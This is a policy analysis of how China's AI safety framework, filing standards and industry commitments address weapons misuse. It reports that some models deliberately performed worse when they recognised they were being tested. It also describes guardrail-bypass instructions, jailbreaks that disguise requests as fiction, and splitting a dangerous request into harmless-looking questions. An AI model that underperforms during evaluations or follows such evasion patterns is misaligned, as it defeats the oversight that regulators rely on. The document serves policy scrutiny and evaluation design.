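The committee also did not say how a provider should verify who its users are. A provider could, for example, give the public a restricted model and verified researchers a fuller one. The phrase "actual application scenarios" seems to allow this, but it does not mention credentials, employers or biosafety approval. Without such checks, a provider has only users' own claims to rely on, and a malicious user can claim to be a vaccine researcher.

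TC260's third edition describes weaknesses in safeguards more openly than before. It says that the safety mechanisms of closed models have opaque rules, that outsiders struggle to audit them, that users cannot adjust them, and that they distinguish poorly between situations. The last fault matters a great deal for dual-use science, where the same question may be routine in a hospital laboratory and alarming elsewhere. The edition also covers attackers who insert instructions to bypass a model's guardrails. It lists stolen credentials among the risks of agents, and an attacker could use these to get around limits based on identity.

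The third edition also sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's discussion of it. This shifts some responsibility to users, which is understandable because a provider cannot enforce service limits on a copy it does not run.

### Tracing end use

The other measure that mentions weapons calls for a better ability "to trace the end use of AI systems" in order to prevent high-risk applications such as making weapons of mass destruction. This resembles end-use checks in export control, where a seller of sensitive equipment asks who will ultimately use it and for what. Such checks are probably harder for an AI service, which may have millions of users who can each change purpose from one question to the next, than for a seller of machine tools, which may have a few hundred customers and can refuse a sale.

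TC260 did not assign this task to anyone. The service operator is best placed to do it because it holds the accounts and conversation records. A minimal version would link each request to an account and keep the record for a fixed period. A stronger one would look for patterns across conversations, such as a user who asks separately about growing a pathogen, drying it and spreading it. The measure does not specify how long to keep records, what pattern should cause concern or whether to tell the police. It also sets no target for "improve the ability", so a company that improved slightly each year could say that it complied.

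Tracing can intrude on users' privacy, a concern TC260 acknowledged a few lines later in the same edition. It called for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that analyse users' questions to profile their identity, preferences and "personal mindset". An operator that searches conversations for signs of a weapons project does something similar. Companies can follow both measures if they keep the search narrow and let few people see the results, but TC260 left them to work out that balance themselves.

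According to Geopolitechs, the second edition added logging and watermarking to the guidelines for running a service, and traceability for AI-generated content to the governance measures. Logs are useful for addressing weapons misuse, but watermarks are much less useful because they can show that a text came from an AI system but not what the reader did with it. CCTV's report on the third edition also mentions building up traceability, along with testing and content identification.

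The example in the 2024 measure is manufacturing weapons, which comes late in a project. By then the user may already have had all the help they wanted from the model, and the remaining evidence is more likely to be in equipment purchases than in chat records.

### Monitoring and emergency response

TC260's 2024 framework called for better detection and mitigation of risks on platforms that host several models, and its governance chapter called for emergency plans and drills. Companies and government share this work. The framework's second edition made the companies' part more concrete. Geopolitechs lists kill switches among the technical measures, the ability to return to an earlier version of a model among the development guidelines, and shared risk databases among the governance measures.

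Officials presenting the third edition said a company should be able to discover, locate and deal with problems, and should build safety into each stage from a product's design to its withdrawal, according to CCTV. Li Yangchun said that testing should run through the whole process, with both scheduled and emergency tests, and that its content should change as the technology does.

Most of these tools suit a malfunctioning system. If an update makes a model unreliable, the company can stop the harm by restoring the previous version. In weapons misuse, the model may be running as designed, and switching it off does not remove the knowledge a user has already gained. The useful response is to preserve the records, suspend the account, look for other users who asked similar things, and contact the authorities quickly.

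To judge whether a company was ready to do this, an assessor would want to know what counts as a weapons incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast. Concordia AI found that TC260's September 2025 incident guide, the natural place for those answers, does not explicitly address frontier risks. A company's emergency plan could therefore be complete by the guide's standards and still include no procedure for a user who appears to be making a pathogen.

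### How the framework grades risk

TC260 has tried to match the effort to the risk, because no company can apply every measure at full strength to every product. The first edition introduced the idea of grading AI systems but did not develop it. It also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reached a certain threshold, but did not specify the threshold.

The second edition set out a scheme for grading risks, which the regulator's announcement described modestly as "exploring risk grading methods". The scheme has three factors:

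- **Application scenario:** what people use the system for and in what setting.
- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the system is.
- **Scale of application:** how widely people use it.

An assessor uses them to place a risk at one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

The 2026 edition keeps the three factors. In its second principle, TC260 calls for grading risks first and then choosing measures to match (进而匹配应对措施). Appendix 1, whose title still refers to "grading principles", gives the details. CCTV described the closer match between measures and risk levels as one of the edition's main changes. The law scholar Wen Yuheng defended this approach as a "dynamic balance" between safety and innovation, arguing that regulators should ask for stricter measures where the risk is higher and relax them where it is lower.

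The factors measure different things, and the principle does not set how much each should count or whether a very high score on one can outweigh low scores on the others. Whoever applies it must make those choices, which determine how a small system with dangerous expertise is graded.

### The draft standard of July 2026

TC260 has begun to turn the scheme into a national standard. On 15 July 2026 it published a draft for developers and operators to use in classifying and grading the security of their own AI applications. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year is probably an error, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication. If so, comments closed the day before TC260 released the framework's third edition.

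Under the draft, an assessor first classifies the application by its scenario, task and intelligence. Scenarios include finance, healthcare, education and public services. Tasks include generating content, supporting decisions and controlling something autonomously. The assessor then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assigns one of five levels. If the results differ, the highest level applies. An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

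The draft differs from the framework in two ways that matter for weapons. It replaces scale with task as one of the main dimensions, so the number of users can affect the grade only through the estimates of likelihood and severity. It also applies the strictest result, so a low score in one area can't cancel out a high one in another.

The draft covers applications, so it is less clear how it applies to a model released without one. The same model could receive a low grade in a translation tool and a high grade in a laboratory assistant. This makes sense if the danger comes from how the model is used, but it gives the original developer little reason to consider what others might build with it.

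### Grading two systems

Two hypothetical products show how much these choices matter. The first is a virology assistant that helps 300 vetted scientists at ten research institutes plan experiments and diagnose failed ones, but does not control any equipment. The second is a general chatbot with 100 million users that can search the web and carry out tasks online.

| Factor | Virology assistant | Mass-market chatbot |
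|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Professional work with pathogens | Everyday questions from the public |
| Level of intelligence | Expert in one field, limited elsewhere | Broadly capable, with some autonomy |
| Scale of application | 300 users | 100 million users |

**Application scenario.** The assistant should score higher here because its users handle pathogens, provided the assessor recognises laboratory research as a sensitive setting. The draft's examples include healthcare, and in July 2026 TC260 called for help with guides for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but a research laboratory does not clearly fit any of these categories.

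The framework's phrase for **level of intelligence**, 智能化水平, more naturally suggests general ability and independence, and the chatbot scores higher on those. The assistant might score higher if the phrase also includes expertise in a dangerous field.

**Scale of application.** The chatbot gets the highest possible score and the assistant the lowest.

TC260 does not assign numbers to the factors, but a rough calculation shows how the method of combining them could affect the grade. Suppose each factor is scored from 1 to 5 and the grade is the average. The assistant might score 4 for scenario, 3 for intelligence and 1 for scale, an average of 2.7. The chatbot might score 3, 4 and 5, an average of 4. Even if an assessor raised the assistant's first two scores to the maximum of 5 because of its dangerous knowledge, its average would be only 3.7, still below the chatbot's. If the highest single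 factor set the grade instead, those raised scores would put the assistant at level 5, the same as the chatbot.

Under the draft standard, dangerous knowledge can lead more directly to a high grade. At worst, the virology assistant could help someone cause an epidemic, which would be just as severe however few customers the product had. An assessor who counted this among the risks to the physical world could justify a high grade despite its low likelihood, while one who considered only wrong answers and damaged experiments would probably choose a low or moderate grade. If the institutes later connected the assistant to laboratory robots, its task would change to autonomous control, which would be another reason to raise the grade.

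There is a good argument for counting scale, however. Suppose one person in ten million would try to use AI to make a biological weapon. The chatbot would then have about ten such users, while the assistant, with 300 users in total, would have an expected 0.00003. Suppose also that the chatbot raises each such person's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and the assistant raises it by 0.5 points. The chatbot would add 0.001 expected successes and the assistant 0.00000015, so the chatbot would be more than 6,000 times as dangerous, even though it helps each one only a fiftieth as much.

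This result depends on the assistant staying with its vetted users. People who want to make a weapon would look for the specialist tool. If the same ten people obtained it through stolen accounts or a public release, it would add 0.05 expected successes, fifty times as many as the chatbot. The current number of users is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A better measure would be based on who could gain access and how much the system would help them. Western capability thresholds start from how much the system would help, whereas TC260's three factors address neither directly.

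Developers and operators would grade their own applications under the draft, and the assistant's operator would have an interest in a low grade. Outside checks could correct a biased grade, but they rely on tests, and TC260 reports in the third edition that some models have deliberately performed worse after recognising that they were being evaluated. A model that did this would receive too low a score for intelligence, and its operator might apply weaker safeguards than the system needed.

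## What Chinese rules and standards require before launch

The framework's advice on weapons data is voluntary, but a Chinese developer must complete a filing before opening a chatbot to the public in mainland China. The filing rules do not mention weapons, and neither does the national standard that developers now use for the required tests. An earlier version of the standard mentioned them in one sentence, but assessors were not required to check that developers followed it.

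### Duties under the Interim Measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public. Article 4 prohibits obscenity, false and harmful information, and content that incites subversion, endangers national security, advocates terrorism or extremism, or promotes violence. It also prohibits providers and users from endangering other people's physical or mental well-being. Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under several of these prohibitions, but the article does not mention any specific weapon.

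Article 14 of the Measures contains the duty most directly relevant to weapons misuse, and it applies after launch. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Making a nerve agent at home is a crime, so the duty would apply. This partly fills a gap in TC260's framework, which does not specify whether an operator should report a suspicious user. But the duty begins only when the provider discovers illegal activity, and the Measures do not direct providers to look for signs of a weapons project.

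The filing requirement in Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could sway public opinion or help people organise. Officials read this broadly, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. In practice, the requirement applies to ordinary chatbots and image generators, including those that customers reach through a programming interface (API), and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

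Whether a service must file therefore depends on its reach and influence. A virology assistant that serves only vetted scientists at a few institutes might never need to file, however much information about pathogens it can provide.

### From application to approval

A provider usually files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, calls this "dual filing". The service filing is much harder than the algorithm filing, which dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and which Bit Wise found largely a formality.

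For the second filing, the company tests its own model, then submits a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives the provincial regulator accounts for questioning the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the questioning, but could not name them. There is no public list of what officials test.

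If a model is unsatisfactory, it does not formally fail; the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes for many rounds, until officials are satisfied. Both the provincial and the national regulator must approve the service, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025).

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had filed successfully. Many of the others had probably never applied, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may not have planned to launch them publicly.

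The number of filed services was 302 at the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put it at 748 a year later, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) put it at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship or conversation.

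A product that calls an already filed model goes through a shorter process, registering with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the same date, 955 such products had registered. The CAC does not describe any separate test for what such a product adds, such as a library of scientific papers that the model can search.

Bit Wise's account of how officials handle applications is the best available, but it is now more than two years old. Its sources contradicted one another on some points, including whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents. The CAC's director promised in August 2024 to simplify filing and reduce its cost to companies, so the procedure may now be less demanding.

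### What the current standard tests

Providers use GB/T 45654-2025, translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), to prepare for filing. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, which all provide AI services, helped draft it.

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

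- **Core socialist values (8 risks):** among them subversion, harm to national security, terrorism, violence and false information.
- **Discrimination (9):** for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or occupation.
- **Commercial violations (5):** such as revealing trade secrets or infringing copyright.
- **Other people's rights (7):** including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health.
- **Special service types (2):** inaccurate or useless answers in settings such as medical information, where errors matter more.

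The provider writes its own test questions and must update them at least once a month. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. Two smaller banks must contain at least 500 questions each. One has questions the model should refuse, and the other has questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so that a provider cannot pass by making the model avoid these topics.

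| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
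| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

These pass marks match those in the standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), better known as TC260-003. TC260-003 included all of them in its main text, but the national standard's main text requires only the 90% mark, and the others are in an appendix marked "for reference".

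Officials may expect more than the minimum. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, advised developers in 2024 to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

Providers can hire an outside agency to run these tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none did. The tests use plain questions and answers. Providers must watch for malicious inputs once the service is running, but before launch they do not have to show how the model responds when a tester disguises a forbidden request as fiction or research. Such red-teaming would matter a great deal for weapons, because someone who wants a toxin has good reason to hide the purpose.

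The main test's 90% mark applies to the model's direct output, before any outside filter removes or replaces an answer, so a company cannot pass by putting a keyword filter in front of an unsafe model. This helps if the company later publishes the weights, because users who download them do not get the company's filters.

### Training data

A provider must sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter everything it keeps. The standard also requires records of where the data came from, respect for copyright and consent for personal information. Lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that officials would find the rules on sources and copyright hard to enforce, and one anonymous technology worker argued that companies could conceal the data they had used.

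These rules do not implement the framework's instruction to exclude sensitive weapons data. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to the 29 risks in the first four groups, which mostly concern political, discriminatory, commercial and personal harm. An organic chemistry journal would probably pass even with many papers on highly toxic compounds, since publishing such research is legal. A developer could follow the standard and still train its model on most of the open literature relevant to chemical weapons.

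### The sentence on biological and chemical weapons

TC260-003, released in February 2024, covered extreme risks in its general provisions. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that someone might use generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". The passage did not mention nuclear weapons or missiles, which TC260 included in the framework seven months later.

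The safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8 of TC260-003, and the sentence about weapons was in chapter 4. A provider could therefore do nothing about weapons and still report that it fully met the requirements. TC260 attached no test questions, pass mark or record-keeping to the sentence, and TC260-003 was not legally binding. The sentence reads like a duty because the translators used "shall", which marks a requirement in Chinese standards, as in others, while "should" marks a recommendation.

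Bit Wise noticed that the drafters had removed the sentence about weapons from the May 2024 draft of the national standard, and it is also missing from the final text of GB/T 45654-2025. The drafters gave no reason. They may have cut it because nobody could assess it, or because TC260 was already planning to cover extreme risks in the framework, which came out four months after the draft. TC260's warning about weapons is now in the framework, which companies do not have to follow, rather than in the document they use for filing.

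### How a weapons question would count today

Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the model gives a correct, neutral answer. The assessor has to decide whether the answer contains one of the 31 risks, and several entries come close:

- **Promotion of terrorism or extremism** fits a request that mentions an attack. It fits a purely technical answer badly, because explaining a synthesis does not promote anything.
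- **Endangering national security** is broad enough, but its wording pairs security with harm to the "national image", which suggests political content.
- **Endangering the physical or mental health of another** describes the result well. It belongs to the fourth group, however, so the refusal bank does not have to cover it.
- **Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations** is probably the best fit. Chinese criminal law punishes teaching people how to commit crimes, and detailed instructions for a nerve agent could count as that.

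Concordia AI reports that the Chinese safety benchmark the AIIA and CAICT launched in April 2024 included questions on hazardous chemicals as an example of violations of the law.

Even if an assessor classified every weapons answer correctly, a model could score above the 90% pass mark while answering every sampled weapons question dangerously. Suppose a provider has a bank of 2,000 questions, puts all its weapons questions under "other prohibited content", and writes only the minimum of 50 for that category. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5%.

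The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on weapons, a sample of 300 would include about 12. A model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96% and pass. The provider could also leave out weapons questions entirely, as long as it filled the category with questions about other illegal content. Officials might catch the problem in their own tests, but there is no public evidence that they ask about weapons.

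The standard's rule on refusals makes indirect questions even harder to handle. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Someone planning an attack can divide the work into questions about solvents, equipment and storage, none of which is obviously extreme. The rule makes sense for a chemistry student who asks the same questions, but a developer who trains a model to be cautious about combinations of them may be violating the text of the standard.

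### Who does not have to file

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company can therefore run its most capable model internally for months without filing. The exemption also covers services offered only to users abroad, and Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home. The CAC can, however, have foreign services blocked if they reach users in China and break the rules.

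The Measures do not mention releasing model weights. They define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API. A developer that only uploads weights does not generate content for anyone, so it most likely does not have to file, though the text does not settle this. A company that later uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to file, but someone who downloads them for private use would not.

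TC260-003 put some indirect pressure on model developers by requiring providers that built on another company's foundation model to choose one that had been filed. Lawyers disagreed about whether this ruled out foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3 or whether providers could use them after enough fine-tuning. The national standard dropped this clause. The gap for model developers may be smaller in practice, since a developer that also runs a public chatbot in China has to file that service.

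### What changed in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision" (translation from Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China’s Cyber Security Law in Effect*). Concordia AI found that the article places no new duty on developers.

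The amendment also increased fines for breaches of cybersecurity obligations and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress. These changes may matter more to AI companies than the new Article 20 does, because regulators punish many breaches of the Interim Measures under the Cybersecurity Law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* argues that Article 20 gives later AI rules a statutory basis. The legislature had an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft.

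In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry, MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts to build a new AI safety benchmark. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, which the centre helped to draft, also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark will probably use the same list, which has no separate category for weapons.

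The centre's planned benchmark would still improve on the existing tests by combining automated stress testing with human review and by including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Testers could use the same methods to check whether a disguised request for a pathogen protocol succeeds. But MIIT is responsible for the benchmark and the CAC for filing, and Chen does not report that a good score would count towards approval.

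Neither these 2026 documents nor the draft grading standard sets a test for weapons capability. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's AI safety working group discussed 16 proposed national standards in Shanghai in May. One of them could introduce such a test, but the priorities made public so far are different. AI Safety in China reports that TC260's work on agents led to proposals for eight standards, on subjects such as security testing and how agents connect to one another. The January 2025 standards plan included work on loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

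### Censorship system or licence system

Bit Wise concluded that political censorship is the "bottom line" of the standard, and the keyword requirements support this. The standard requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each form of discrimination, but requires none for the other three groups. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected officials to concentrate on content in their own tests too. Sheehan and Singer see the same priority across China's binding AI rules. If this view is right, an approved filing is good evidence that a chatbot handles Chinese politics as the government wishes, but very weak evidence that it would refuse to help someone poison people.

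Others focus more on the power that filing gives the state. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who saw the procedure as mere registration with local offices. Sheehan argued in earlier work that filing had become more like a licence, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Evidence from 2024 supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, because officials tested models before launch and could keep them offline. Bit Wise suggested that such a system could become a powerful way to govern the risks of future frontier models.

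Both views can be true, since the system's purpose is censorship and it pursues that through licensing. TC260 could easily amend the standard to list weapons of mass destruction as a 32nd risk and require questions about them in both question banks. To be of much use, the new category would need its own pass mark, so that good answers on other subjects could not offset dangerous ones. It would also need assessors who know enough biology and chemistry to tell a working protocol from a plausible but wrong one. Even then, a question bank could not measure uplift, which is how much a model increases someone's ability to build a weapon.

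The CAC also approves too many services for specialists to examine each one in depth. It approved 497 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering a thorough review only for higher-risk models. Weapons tests would fit well into that kind of system, provided officials chose models by their dangerous abilities as well as by their audience. The tests would still miss any model that never enters the approval procedure, and the Interim Measures do not appear to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights while its chatbot is waiting for approval.

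## The industry safety commitments of December 2024

The filing rules do not require tests for weapons misuse, but companies can promise more. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six AI safety commitments drawn up by the AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT manages. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called them the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. The commitments do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and they set no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model.

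### Who signed

The first signatories included most of China's leading AI developers:

- large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- start-ups that build language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai
- older AI specialists: 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- telecoms and security companies: 360 Security, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

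In the English translation of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", the translator's rendering of its legal name, so a search for "DeepSeek" will not find it.

According to Concordia AI, five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

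The most notable companies that did not sign are Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo did sign the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, so a company's absence does not prove that its leaders are unconcerned. ByteDance's position is unclear because its cloud business signed, but a separate unit, Seed, develops its models.

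### The six commitments

Companies promise to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams and manage risks throughout a system's life, but they do not promise to give these teams the power to delay a launch. CAICT found that in large companies the safety team usually belongs to one business department and struggles to coordinate the research, IT and legal staff whose help it needs.

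ByteDance may have dealt with that problem. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it has put data and safety work in a new department at the same level as Seed and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The department reportedly finds, generates, cleans and evaluates training data. It would be well placed to filter out weapons material, but TechNode does not list that among the department's tasks.

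In the first commitment, companies also promise to take "appropriate" safety measures when releasing open-source models. This is probably the most relevant promise for companies that publish model weights, but the text does not define "appropriate". A company could claim to have complied whether it removed dangerous knowledge from the model before release or only added a licence that bans misuse.

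Companies promise to have specialists red-team a model before releasing or updating it. This goes further than the national standard used for filing, which relies on plain questions. Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming either, as the law professor Zhang Linghan explained in an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, which are all fields where companies sell AI products. A tester could cover healthcare by checking whether a model recommends safe drug doses, without checking whether it would help someone poison people.

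In the commitment on data protection, companies promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control who can see it. The English text also includes a promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs". The Chinese wording, as reissued in July 2025, shows that this refers to leaks of business secrets, personal information and files that users have uploaded, not to instructions for weapons. The commitments have no equivalent of TC260's measure on keeping weapons data out of training, published three months before the commitments.

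**Infrastructure security.** Companies promise to monitor their hardware and software, simulate attacks on them and plan for incidents. These steps could make it harder to steal an unreleased model and strip out its safeguards. They do little to protect a model whose weights the company has already published.

**Transparency.** Companies promise to disclose their safety measures, describe what their models can and cannot do, and tell the public about potential risks. They can disclose the risks in a service agreement. A company could publish the results of testing a model for weapons risks under this commitment, but a general warning in its terms of use would also satisfy it.

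**Safety research.** Companies promise to study risks in new applications and share their findings. The examples are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Research on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would fit this commitment, but the commitment does not specifically call for it.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and one Chinese company, Zhipu. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

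Singer thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly, since some of the language is identical. He saw a pattern in which China launches its own version of an idea before joining an international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025.

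Few Chinese companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories in early 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
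| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists, before a release or update; no particular threats specified |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Required, with reasons and examples | None; companies set their own "safety risk baselines" |
| Promise not to develop or deploy beyond a threshold | Yes, if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | None |
| Published safety framework | Due by the Paris summit | Not required |
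| Outside scrutiny | Companies explain what part governments, academics and others play | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Covered explicitly | Covered only by general infrastructure security |
| Training data security | Not covered | Covered in detail |
| Open-source releases | Not covered | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

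The two texts are most similar on procedures such as red-teaming, safety research and telling the public what a model can do, but they differ most on what a company must do after an alarming test result.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company continues developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can reduce the risk that far.

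The closest Chinese equivalent is the promise to set "safety risk baselines" (安全风险基线). In the English version these baselines should be "realistic", while in the Chinese text of July 2025 they should fit a company's actual needs (符合实际需求). The commitments set no consequences for a model that falls short of the baselines.

A red team might find, a week before launch, that a model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen. A company that had signed only the Chinese commitments would already have kept its promise to test the model. It would still have to follow its own risk management process and tell the public about the risks, but it could launch the model without clearly breaking any commitment. A Seoul signatory would have to compare the finding with its threshold and, if the risk was too high, add safeguards or cancel the launch. It might have set the threshold so high that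 the model passed, but outsiders could at least read it and object.

The Seoul text does not mention weapons either, but it says that companies' thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments have joined. China is a party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, so a Chinese company would find it hard to justify leaving those weapons out.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines.

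Singer suggested that thresholds were missing because red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost growth and was trying to reassure technology companies after its crackdown on them. Chinese companies may also regard the decision to stop as the state's responsibility. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for this attitude, calling full deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

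Deference would be more reassuring if the state had a clear procedure for halting a dangerous model. The filing system lets officials keep a public chatbot offline, but it does not cover models that companies use only internally. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of high-risk AI, according to Concordia AI.

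### The expanded text of July 2025

The AIIA's commitments formed the basis of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CAICT, a member of the network, led the work, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, helped present the text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025.

The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now includes a promise to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios" (防范其在高危场景的潜在滥用风险). This is the closest either version comes to mentioning weapons. The word 高危 ("high-risk") suggests serious danger and would fit a biological or chemical weapon, but it could also describe an attack on a power grid. The text doesn't define the term or give examples.

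The drafters knew about the weapons risk. According to Concordia AI, Yu warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Ten months earlier, TC260 had published a list of weapons that the drafters could have copied. They have not explained their wording, but they may have preferred a broad phrase that more companies could accept.

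They also removed the references to agents and robots from the sixth commitment. Concordia AI reports that the AIIA later covered agents in a separate pledge.

A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including taking part in global discussions on AI safety and sharing experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It also covers public education, skills training and narrowing the gap between those who can use AI and those who cannot. A company could therefore do a good deal under this commitment without exchanging any information about dangerous capabilities.

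The English and Chinese preambles differ slightly. In English, self-discipline is a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community", while in Chinese it is a key to gaining the trust of society (社会信任). CnAISDA apparently adapted the English version for foreign readers.

Shanghai AI Lab, a founding member of CnAISDA, published a more specific risk management framework with Concordia AI during the same conference. It sets red lines and early warning indicators for several severe risks, including biological and chemical ones. The lab wrote it as guidance for developers, and the CnAISDA text contains no request for companies to adopt it.

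### Did companies refuse to sign?

In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. Readers could easily take this to mean that DeepSeek had declined to renew its commitments.

A commenter on the article called this highly misleading, arguing that the July text was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet. The commenter also pointed out that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

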